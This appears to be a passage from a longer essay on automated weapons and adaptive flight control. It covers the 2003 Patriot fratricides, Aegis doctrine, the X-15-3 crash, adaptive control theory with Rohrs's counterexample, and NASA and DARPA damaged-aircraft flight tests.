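On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* from central Iraq. In Hawley's account, Patriot displayed a false track of an incoming ballistic missile, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor, a newer type that carries its own seeker, searched for a ballistic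 missile, found none and hit the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command gave a different account in the summary it released in December 2004. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the headquarters, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the aircraft for a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the other units more confident, and the headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the summary did not explain how.

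In both accounts, the crews believed a ballistic missile was approaching, but the accounts differ on whether the track on the screen was the F/A-18 or no real object, and on whether anyone meant to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), which also investigated Patriot's performance, acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

If Hawley is right, this was a pure mode error, and the new safeguard helped to cause it. With launchers on standby, a battery does nothing in either mode, so operators cannot tell the mode from its behaviour. With launchers at ready, a semi-automatic battery waits for permission and an automatic one fires. The order to bring launchers to ready therefore had different effects depending on a setting that had made no visible difference until then. Someone who knew the setting could have predicted the launch with near certainty. The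 tactical director's mistaken confidence was worse than uncertainty, because an unsure director might have asked.

### Rules written for a different sky

Nobody decided to shoot at an aircraft in either case. Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board considered it a substantial success in that job. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The Board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war.

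A system can seem very reliable and still be dangerous. Patriot made two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 aircraft sorties, or one in 20,500. But it made only 11 engagements in the war, so 18% of them were mistakes. A pilot would care about the first figure, while an operator deciding whether to believe an alarm needs something closer to the second. The record was worse for anti-radiation missiles. If nine of the 11 engagements were against real ballistic missiles and one was against the F/A-18, then Patriot engaged only one supposed anti-radiation missile, which was actually the Tornado.

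Testing before the war could hardly have shown whether mistaken shootdowns would be rare enough. If the Army had wanted an expected 0.1 mistaken shootdowns in a war of this size, it would have needed a rate of one in 410,000 sorties, one-twentieth of the actual rate. By a common statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that the rate was that low would take about three times as many sorties, or 1.23 million, flown in conditions like those of the war without a mistaken shootdown.

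Scharre uses the two shootdowns as examples of "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly linked that one failure quickly leads to another. Each failure may be minor or unlikely, but with enough use some combination of them will cause an accident. In Scharre's account, such systems may behave as expected in most conditions, but operators cannot be sure where those conditions end.

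Hawley also calls the shootdowns normal accidents, but he thought the kind of error involved was foreseeable. He writes that researchers who study how people work with machines are very good at predicting what kinds of errors will happen, but poor at predicting when or how many. After the war, a senior technical specialist from the Army's investigation told him that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened". There were also warnings during the invasion. A report in the AI Incident Database quotes a witness named Riggs, who saw Patriot operators tracking spurious missiles and a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, running into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

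### Having a veto and being able to use it

Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into predicting what it will do and correcting it when it does something else. In principle, Patriot crews could correct the system by withholding approval in semi-automatic mode, halting an engagement in automatic mode, or aborting a missile in flight. To do any of these in time, an operator must be paying attention, have a reason to doubt the system, and know which action will stop it.

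Crews struggle to stay attentive because so little happens. In 2004 the head of the Army's air defence centre, Major General Michael Vane, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect people to watch a machine for long periods and then step in reliably at the right moment, especially as they lose practice at the task.

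Patriot crews were even less likely to doubt the system. The British inquiry found that the Army trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It cites Patriot as an example of people following a wrong instruction from the machine, as opposed to failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The bias is understandable here, because an operator who waited too long over a real anti-radiation missile could lose the radar and perhaps the crew.

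Yet waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry thought the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew could have used their veto by waiting a little longer, but nothing on the screen gave them a reason to.

Scharre describes a case in which an operator did have a reason to doubt the system. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov's doubt came from what he knew about nuclear war, which did not depend on the sensors.

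The Patriot crews in the F/A-18 shootdown seemed to have outside confirmation, but their sources may not have been independent. Suppose each of two radars has a one in 1,000 chance of showing a false missile at a given moment. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that both show one at once is one in a million. If the same interference always affects both, the chance is still one in 1,000, and the second report adds no information. Operators who don't know whether the errors are related can't tell how much agreement between two batteries should raise their confidence that a missile is real.

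An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crew still believed they had fired at a ballistic missile. Central Command eventually decided against any discipline. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and the official requirement for human control often meant little more than "having a warm body" at the console.

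Scharre measures risk partly by how much damage a weapon could do before someone can correct it, because a human who fails to prevent the first mistake may still prevent the next. Among the weapons Scharre compares, all of which attack radars, the HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has chosen. The Harpy, a small drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and choose its own target. The same fault in recognising radars would be more dangerous in a Harpy, and worse still in a drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval to fire them. Identical weapons are also likely to share a flaw, so a whole fleet could fail in the same way at once. Each of Patriot's false alarms led to the loss of one aircraft, and commanders could change the procedures afterwards, though their first change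 created the conditions for the second accident.

### What would have saved the aircraft

One reading of the accidents is that the Army automated too much. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and the speed of the action that followed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss of the Tornado. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley's more specific complaint is that the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement without taking it over.

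The other reading puts more weight on poor identification equipment and training. The Board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air defence systems did not share information well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone". In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its crew took for an enemy missile site. This supports the second reading, because identification failed badly even though Patriot's automation was not involved in the mistake. The British minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado (Caplin (2004)).

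The second reading is stronger for the Tornado. The inquiry stated that a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the engagement. If Scharre is right about the mode, a human was already in the loop, so another approval by someone with the same screen and training might not have prevented the engagement.

The F/A-18 case is harder to judge because whether better IFF or semi-automatic mode would have helped depends on which account is correct. If the track was false, as Hawley says, better IFF would have done little because there was no aircraft there to answer a query. Semi-automatic mode would have helped, because the order to make the launchers ready would not have fired anything. If the headquarters mistook a real aircraft for a missile and ordered the launch, as Central Command said, better identification might have saved White, but semi-automatic mode probably would not have.

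Some writers trace failures to how the military buys and designs its systems. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames a disconnect between soldiers and software developers. It cites an earlier Patriot failure, in which the computer lost precision after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, similarly treats brittleness and opacity as design problems that operators can do little about once a system is in service. This argument is persuasive for Patriot's broad missile criteria, which no crew could have been expected to correct within a minute.

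After the war, the Army trained crews to question the computer's classifications and had them practise incidents like those of 2003. But Hawley reported that by 2017 training was still not much longer, soldiers moved on before they became truly proficient, and crews still made similar errors in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Aegis and rules prepared in advance

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against many of the same threats, and it too can fire automatically. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's organisation and training favoured relying on the system, while the Navy's favoured human judgment. Aegis crews also prepare the packages of automatic behaviour described earlier, which the captain can activate.

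A package might let the system fire by itself at anything very fast and low that approaches from a hostile coast, and require permission for everything else. A crew that has written and tested such a rule can predict what the system will do much better than a crew that receives generic criteria from a manufacturer. The British inquiry called for something similar when it said Patriot's criteria should be based on the Iraqi threat. A package that excluded the speeds and heights of aircraft returning to Kuwait might have prevented Patriot from shooting down the Tornado.

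The benefit depends on keeping the packages few and simple. If a captain could switch ten packages on or off independently, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a crew that had tested each package separately could still be surprised by how two of them behave together.

Preparation also cannot ensure that the crew correctly identifies what is in the sky. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computers correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues attribute the harm in their Aegis case to a bias against the automation, the reverse of the Patriot problem.

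It happened again on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), one missile hit the first aircraft, whose crew ejected, and the other missed the second. The investigation found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team could not help restore it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training with the rest of the group and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the group had been in the Red Sea for only a week and had just come under attack from Houthi drones and missiles.

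In its summary, the Navy does not blame any unexpected action by the automation. The *Gettysburg* case therefore does not refute the claim that packages make Aegis more predictable to its crew, but it shows that this may do little to help a pilot, because the ship's behaviour also depends on the crew's judgment, which can be less predictable than the software. The comparison with Patriot does not prove that the Navy's method is safer, because the two systems operated in different airspace with different amounts of friendly traffic.

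A package is less flexible because it is written for an expected mission. Narrow criteria produce fewer false alarms but may miss a weapon that nobody thought the enemy had. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force went much further in this direction and barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That made the batteries very predictable, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. The batteries did not fire again in that campaign, and fortunately Iraq launched no more missiles for them to intercept.

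*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) illustrates the same danger with a fictional attack on an Aegis destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew has set the system to require permission before it fires, a sensible choice for a peacetime patrol, where a mistaken launch could start a war. Supersonic missiles then hit the ship less than five seconds after the general alarm and sink it. A captain could keep a package of wartime settings ready, but someone would still have to recognise the attack and switch packages before the missiles hit.

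## Flight controls that retune themselves: the X-15 crash and the damaged-aircraft tests

In adaptive control, a controller adjusts its own settings during operation to suit a vehicle whose behaviour has changed or that engineers don't understand well. The settings are numbers that can drift through a wide range, and the pilot usually cannot see them. This makes them harder to check than a Patriot battery's automatic mode, which anyone at the console could in principle have looked up.

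Ordinary autopilots use fixed settings or take them from a table that engineers prepared for different speeds and altitudes. Such tables have no entry for an aircraft that has just lost half a wing. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the interest in adaptive control to the autopilots of the 1950s, when high-performance aircraft began to fly in too wide a range of conditions for constant settings to work. A 1957 definition that still fits describes an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it.

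### How the adjustment works

The simplest case has one quantity to control. Let x be the aircraft's roll rate and u the deflection of its control surfaces. The aircraft, which engineers call the plant, follows

x′ = ax + bu,

where x′ is the rate at which x changes, a describes what the aircraft does if nobody moves the controls, and b is how strongly the surfaces act on it. The engineers don't know a or b. They need only the sign of b, meaning which way the aircraft rolls when a surface moves. They then choose a reference model, which responds to the pilot's command r as they would like the aircraft to respond:

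xₘ′ = aₘxₘ + bₘr.

Here aₘ is negative, so the model settles down after each command. The controller moves the surfaces according to

u = kₓx + kᵣr,

where the gains kₓ and kᵣ set how strongly it reacts to the aircraft's motion and to the pilot's command. Putting this into the first equation gives x′ = (a + bkₓ)x + bkᵣr. The aircraft would match the model exactly if a + bkₓ = aₘ and bkᵣ = bₘ. The gains that meet these two conditions are the true gains, but nobody can calculate them without knowing a and b. The controller instead adjusts its gains using the error e = x − xₘ, the difference between the aircraft and the model:

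kₓ′ = −γ·e·x·sgn(b)

kᵣ′ = −γ·e·r·sgn(b)

The constant γ sets the speed of adjustment, and sgn(b) is +1 or −1. If b is positive and the aircraft is rolling right faster than the model, e and x are both positive, so kₓ falls and the surfaces oppose the roll more strongly. If damage reversed the effect of the controls, sgn(b) would have the wrong sign and each adjustment would increase the error.

Earlier update rules had no guarantee of stability. The MIT rule of 1958 moved each setting in whichever direction reduced the error. As Annaswamy and Fradkov recount, it could make the aircraft unstable if too much delay separated the measurement of the error from the adjustment. In the 1960s researchers began to derive the updates from a Lyapunov function, a quantity rather like energy that the engineer can prove will never increase. For the equations above, let p and q be the amounts by which kₓ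 and kᵣ differ from their true values. Subtracting the model from the aircraft gives e′ = aₘe + b(px + qr). A suitable function is

V = e²/2 + |b|(p² + q²)/(2γ).

When the updates go into the formula for V′, the terms containing p and q cancel, leaving

V′ = aₘe².

Since aₘ is negative, V falls whenever there is any error and never rises, so the error and the gains stay within bounds. V cannot fall below zero, so the squared error added up over all time is at most the starting value of V divided by |aₘ|. Because that total is finite and a bounded command limits how fast the error can change, the error must shrink to zero.

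But V′ does not depend on p or q. Once e reaches zero, both updates are zero, and the gains stay at whatever values they have reached. Under a constant command, they only need to satisfy px + qr = 0. This is one equation with two unknowns, so a whole line of wrong gains satisfies it, as the true gains do.

For example, suppose a = 1 and b = 1, and the model has aₘ = −2 and bₘ = 2. The controller has found the true gains, kₓ = −3 and kᵣ = 2. While the pilot holds a constant command of r = 1, damage halves b, which changes the true gains to −6 and 4. If the adjustment is slow compared with the aircraft's motion, the gains end at about −3.58 and 1.58. The roll rate returns to exactly 1, as commanded, so nobody watching the aircraft in steady flight could tell that anything was wrong. But the aircraft's equation is now x′ = −0.79x + 0.79r, whereas the model's is x′ = −2x + 2r. At the next abrupt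 command or gust, the aircraft will at first take about two and a half times as long to respond as the model.

So we can predict the output without being able to predict the internal state. The gains are a hidden setting, like θ in the earlier example of the drone with a lost link, and not knowing them starts to matter when conditions change. Two aircraft of the same type, with identical software and the same damage, can end up with different gains because their pilots gave different commands along the way.

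The gains do converge on their true values if the command keeps varying enough, a condition called persistent excitation. A steady sine wave is enough for the two gains here, but somebody has to keep shaking the aircraft to learn about it. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe how the Soviet engineer Feldbaum set out this problem in 1960 under the name dual control. A controller has to probe the system to learn how it behaves and be cautious to keep it stable, and too much of either interferes with the other.

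### The X-15's gain changer

In 1959, before these stability proofs existed, the US Air Force awarded a contract for one of the first adaptive flight controllers. The controller was for the X-15, a rocket aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried to 45,000 feet and released. Over 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, X-15s reached 4,519 mph and 354,200 feet. At that height the air is too thin for control surfaces to work, and they regain their effect very quickly during re-entry.

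In the X-15, the gain was the number of degrees the tail surfaces moved for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. Pilots could select the gains by hand in two of the three aircraft. The third, the X-15-3, had the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96, which set its gains automatically.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then held it there. Unlike the equations above, it did not compare errors with commands. A filter isolated motion at the frequency where the oscillation should appear, and a circuit turned the gain down if the oscillation was larger than a preset level and up if it was smaller. The method needed no measurements of speed or air density. If the control surfaces lost half their effect, the gain at which oscillation began would double,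 and the MH-96 would raise its gain to match.

The adaptive system worked well for most of its 65 flights. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* reports only two persistent failures, each in a single axis. The system damped out oscillations much earlier in re-entry than the fixed-gain controls did. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable when stability was too poor for a pilot to cope without it. In the thicker air lower down, however, pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft about equally.

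The MH-96 was supposed to keep the gain at a critical value, but the gain was often far from it. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements all added some signal at the frequency the filter picked out, which pushed the gain too low. The gain could also rise too high when a large, slow signal saturated the electronics and hid the small oscillation. Pilots usually didn't notice, because the aircraft handled acceptably across a wide range of gains.

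Pilots noticed that familiar cues had disappeared. Lowering the landing gear no longer tilted the nose, because the system corrected for it. The nose did not drop as the aircraft slowed, and the controls felt firm until the pilot lost control. Thompson and Welsh attribute most of this to another feature, rate command, under which the stick sets a rate of rotation. But any controller that compensates well for a change will also hide it. According to Thompson and Welsh, pilots new to the system sometimes felt that it was flying the aircraft instead of them. Some came to appreciate its benefits, while others had a bad experience and went back to distrusting it.

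### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its last flight, with several experiments aboard. One was a probe in a wingtip pod that measured the shock wave in front of the aircraft. The probe's motor had flown before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes. According to NASA (2015), nobody on the project knew that the motor contained a high-voltage part, which would produce electrical arcs in thin air.

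*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline to the second. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began arcing and put noise into the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The MH-96's filter let part of this noise through, and the gains fell.

The noise in the circuit would hardly have mattered in the lower atmosphere, but at the top of the flight the X-15 steered with small rockets called reaction controls. To save fuel, the MH-96 armed these automatically when its average gain reached 90% and disarmed them when it fell below 60%. The designers had used the gain as a sign of thin air, which is reasonable as long as nothing else can change it. The noise kept the gain low, so the rockets were off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and Adams had no light to show him this. Thompson and Welsh note that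 the rockets happened to rearm just before each scheduled manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded whenever Adams tested it.

After a planned rocking of the wings, the aircraft's heading began to drift to the right. Adams should have seen this on the attitude indicator, the main instrument showing which way the aircraft is pointing. But the X-15-3's indicator had both a normal mode and a precision mode for experimental work, in which the same display had a different meaning. Nothing on the instrument showed which mode was on. Adams had switched to the precision mode 87 seconds after launch. The *X-15 Flight Request*, drawn up for an earlier date, had scheduled the switch for engine shutdown at 78 seconds.

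Just under three minutes into the flight, Adams apparently realised that the aircraft was not responding properly and took over the rockets by hand, using a separate stick on the left. His inputs from then on are consistent with his reading the display as though it were in its normal mode. He steered further into the drift instead of correcting it. By the time the aircraft had descended to about 240,000 feet, it was pointing 90° away from its direction of flight. It then went into a spin.

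The ground controllers saw the telemetry become erratic when the arcing started, and Adams reported two malfunction lights and a temporary loss of damping in pitch and roll. Yet they kept telling him that the flight looked good. Two seconds after he first reported the spin, the controller was still giving instructions about an experiment and a camera.

During the spin, a circuit meant to detect a failed gyroscope switched off the yaw damper because the aircraft was turning faster than 20° per second. Adams got no indication of that either. The spin stopped at about 120,000 feet, through some combination of Adams's efforts and the airframe's natural stability, leaving the aircraft diving upside down. The large signals of the spin had hidden the small oscillation that normally held the gain down, so all the gains were at their maximum. The pitch gain should have fallen quickly as the air thickened,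 but it stayed high, and the control loop became unstable.

The result was a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a constant size. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20° at their top speed of 26° per second, so each full cycle took about one and a half seconds. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams could control neither during the oscillation. After 17 seconds the forces on the aircraft broke it up, and Adams died.

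### What was to blame

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal flight accident on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive control. That could suggest that adaptive control is safe or that very few people have flown with it.

Nobody who has studied the crash in detail blames the adaptive system alone. Barshi and colleagues say the root cause was management's failure to test the experiment's equipment at high altitude, and the immediate cause was that neither the aircraft nor the ground controllers warned the pilot. They think Adams could very likely have recovered if the controllers had called off the mission when they saw the malfunctions. The flight request complicates this judgment a little, because under it the pilot was to proceed as planned if the inertial system failed, changing only what the display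 showed.

Thompson and Welsh list several changes to the rest of the aircraft that would have prevented the final oscillation, such as faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll. But they do not excuse the adaptive feature, because its purpose was to work despite such practical shortcomings. They conclude that the system "functioned as designed" and that its designers had not considered this combination of conditions.

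The rockets switched off, the yaw damper cut out, and the gains went first too low and then too high, all unannounced. The display also did not show its mode. Someone who knew all this could have predicted the aircraft's behaviour fairly well. Adams also forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took over by hand, and Barshi and colleagues believe disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle. Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate near maximum gain, but a pilot can act on that knowledge only if something shows that the gain is at its maximum.

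In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used a simulation to test whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They first tried to reproduce the crash with the MH-96, representing the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° in heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller based on Lyapunov methods, which had a fixed part designed for the undamaged aircraft and an adaptive part to deal with failures. It also calculated how much of the error came from surfaces that had already reached their limits, and left that part out of the adjustment. This directly addressed a weakness of the MH-96, whose gain changer went wrong when its signals saturated. With the new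 controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same failure and completed the manoeuvre.

Dydek and colleagues conclude that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but their simulation does not fully support this. It modeled a tail surface losing most of its effect, whereas NASA's accounts describe noise that lowered the gains and disarmed the rockets. It also used a simple automatic controller in place of the pilot, so it could not include a misread display. The simulation shows that the newer design handles a kind of failure that its designers included in their equations, but nobody had modeled the failure Adams met.

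NASA nevertheless used adaptive control again, in the Space Launch System, the heavy rocket that first flew in 2022. The rocket relies mainly on a fixed-gain controller. The adaptive part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA tested the software in 2013 on an F/A-18, which flew more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's. Engineers chose a design simple enough to analyse with the traditional measures of stability. Jeb Orr, who worked on the reanalysis of the crash, argued that a classical pencil-and-paper method explained the X-15's limit cycle and that designers relying only on simulation might have missed it.

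### Rohrs's counterexample

By around 1980, engineers had proofs that adaptive controllers would remain stable. The proofs assumed that the equations for the system being controlled had the right form and that only the numbers in them were unknown. Real aircraft have flexible structures, slow actuators, slack linkages and other features that were missing from the equations.

The X-15's engineers had already met some of these problems. In ground tests, slack in the control linkages let the gain creep up unnoticed until a disturbance took up the slack and the controls shook. A filter meant to keep the system from exciting vibrations in the tail added a delay that caused limit cycles. The engineers found a compromise only by lowering the whole range of permitted gains.

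In 1982 Rohrs and colleagues showed that this was a general weakness of the theory. Small, fast dynamics that the designer had left out of the model could destabilise the standard adaptive laws, even when those dynamics barely affected ordinary flight. The equations above are enough to show how.

Take the plant x′ = −x + 2u, and suppose the pilot commands nothing, so that r and xₘ are zero. Write K for −kₓ, the strength of the feedback. The aircraft then follows x′ = −(1 + 2K)x. On paper it is stable for any positive K, and a larger K only makes it settle faster. Now add the neglected part that Rohrs and colleagues used, a lag that dies away in roughly a fifteenth of a second. In engineers' notation it is 229/(s² + 30s + 229), and it passes slow signals through unchanged. The stability of the whole loop depends on the roots of

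s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0,

and a standard test shows that the loop is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458K. That means K must stay below about 17. Above that, the aircraft oscillates about 2.6 times a second, and the oscillation grows.

A fixed-gain designer would simply choose a K well below 17. The adaptive law has no such ceiling. With no command, the error e is equal to x, and the update for kₓ becomes

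kₓ′ = −γx².

A square is never negative, so kₓ can only fall and the feedback K can only rise. Any sensor noise raises it further. If γ is 1 and noise makes the measured x fluctuate by about 0.1, K rises by 0.01 per second and reaches 17 after 1,700 seconds, or about 28 minutes. A 20-minute test flight would end before then, and the aircraft would fly well throughout.

This is a serious problem for predictability because the aircraft's past behaviour gives no warning. During those 28 minutes it tracks its commands as well as ever, or better, so a tester who recorded only its motion would have more and more reason to trust it.

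Annaswamy and Fradkov sort the replies to Rohrs into two groups. Some researchers kept the law and required a command that varied enough to pin the gains down. Others changed the law, mainly in three ways:

- A dead zone stops the adjustment when the error is smaller than a set size, so noise alone cannot move the gains.
- Leakage adds a term −σkₓ that constantly pulls the gain back towards zero.
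- Projection sets limits that the gains may not cross.

With leakage of σ = 0.001 in the example, the upward push of 0.01 per second balances the leak at K = 10, safely below 17. With projection, the designer could set a limit of 10 directly. Each remedy sacrifices something the original law was meant to provide. A dead zone leaves a small error uncorrected. Leakage makes the gains fade during quiet flight, so the controller loses part of its adjustment for the damage. Projection fails if the damaged aircraft needs a gain outside the limits.

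Many of the early replies held only near the desired operating point. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved a stronger result for plants with a single state, like the one here. With projection, every signal in the system stays bounded for any command, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. However, bounded signals don't guarantee safe flight. The X-15-3's tail surfaces never moved more than 20° in the final oscillation, and the aircraft still crashed.

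Projection may be the most useful of the three for testers because it gives them a finite range of gains to examine. Testing each set of gains separately still isn't enough, since a system can be stable at every fixed gain in the range and misbehave while the gain is changing. Another approach is to leave the adaptive law unchanged and add a separate monitor that takes control near a safety limit, as NASA and the Pentagon did in their Resilient Autonomy project.

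### An F-15 with simulated failures

In the 2000s, NASA tested adaptive control against damage on a crewed aircraft, the NF-15B. This heavily modified F-15 had canards, small extra wings in front of the main ones. Its Intelligent Flight Control System contained a neural network, which is software with many adjustable numbers called weights. Here the weights did much the same job as the gains in the equations above. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* records that in 2006 NASA engaged the network and let it learn in flight while the aircraft's software imposed failures.

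One failure concerned the aircraft's own stability, the *a* in the simple equation. The canards normally moved with the angle of the airflow, which the aircraft needed for stability in pitch. Engineers changed how strongly the canards responded, which made the whole aircraft behave as if its aerodynamics had changed. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that adaptation improved the stability margins, which measure how much further conditions could worsen before the aircraft became unstable.

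The other failure affected the controls, or b. The software froze one of the two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. When the pilot then pulled back on the stick, only one surface moved, so the nose rose with half the expected force and the aircraft also rolled.

Pilots flew in formation and tracked another aircraft in 3 g turns, with the adaptation on and off, and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, a standard scale for how hard an aircraft is to fly. NASA wanted the adaptive system to improve the damaged aircraft by one full level of flying quality. The results for the frozen stabilator were mixed. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report that the pitch response generally improved with adaptation, but that the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced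 oscillation in roll, where the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the motion and make it larger.

One plausible reason is that the pilot and the software were adapting at the same time. A pilot in a damaged aircraft quickly works out how much stick it needs, but if the software is also adjusting, the amount that worked a few seconds ago may now be too much. The Lyapunov proof does not cover this because it treats the command r as given, whereas a pilot chooses each command by watching how the aircraft responded to the last one.

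The NF-15B's engineers had applied the lessons of the 1980s. Bosworth's slides on the project show dead zones on the inputs to the network's updates and limits on its weights. These protect against runaway gains, but the roll oscillation shows that an aircraft can be hard to fly even when its gains don't run away. Later tests at NASA's Langley centre used a remotely flown model of an airliner. In *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky compared a robust fixed controller on this model with the same controller plus an adaptive part. That is the fairest comparison, because a good fixed controller can already tolerate a fair amount of damage.

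### A model F/A-18 that lost much of a wing

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, paid Rockwell Collins to fly a small jet-powered model of an F/A-18 and drop pieces of it in flight. The aircraft flew itself from take-off to landing. In the first test, on 18 April 2007, it released its right aileron, the surface on the wing that controls roll, and Rockwell Collins (2008) reported that the adaptive controller recovered automatically.

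A year later, the model flew with almost half of one wing missing and then with 60% missing, according to FlightGlobal's *Catastrophic in-flight failure of a Boeing F/A-18 Hornet not serious*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it recovered within seconds, regained most of its original flying quality and landed by itself. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins reaches new heights in UAV damage tolerance flight testing* (2010) describes a flight that year in which the model shed 60% of its right wing, 30% of a rudder and 30% of a stabiliser, stayed steady and landed. On another flight it landed safely with its engine off.

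These flights show that software can keep an aircraft under control after damage that would defeat most pilots. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed. The accounts come mainly from the contractor and its sponsor, and cover only a handful of flights. Five successes in five attempts would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 55%. The engineers also chose what fell off and when, whereas a missile would tear the wing unevenly and might also start a fire or cut the wires to the actuators.

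Adaptation also can't restore the lift lost with a missing section of wing. Losing 60% of one wing removes about 30% of the total wing area. Lift grows with the area and with the square of the speed, so the minimum flying speed rises by a factor of about 1/√0.7, or 1.2. This estimate ignores lift from the body, and it ignores the need to keep the two sides in balance, which would raise the speed further. If the controller makes the aircraft handle normally, an operator could slow it to its usual landing speed and lose the aircraft. The X-15 pilots' complaint about missing cues applies even more to drones, because their operators cannot feel the aircraft at all.

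A supporter quoted in DARPA's release expected damage tolerance to reduce the burden of training operators and limit the effect of pilot error. That may be right if the aircraft flies home fully autonomously. But if a person might have to take over, they need to know at least that the aircraft is damaged, what its new limits are and how to switch off the adaptation. In 2010 the company's Dave Vos told FlightGlobal that the technology would be "out there in the operational world shortly", but would not say on which aircraft.

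### Learning Introspective Control

DARPA returned to the subject in 2021 with Learning Introspective Control, or LINC. Earlier work dealt mostly with sudden damage, but LINC also covers the changes that armed forces gradually make to their own equipment. Military vehicles stay in service for decades, and crews add armour, sensors and other loads that the original designers never considered. The X-15's wingtip experiment was a modification of this kind. In DARPA (2021), the programme's manager, John-Francis Mergen, said that each such modification changes the safe operating limits, and the agency warned that modified systems can fail unexpectedly.

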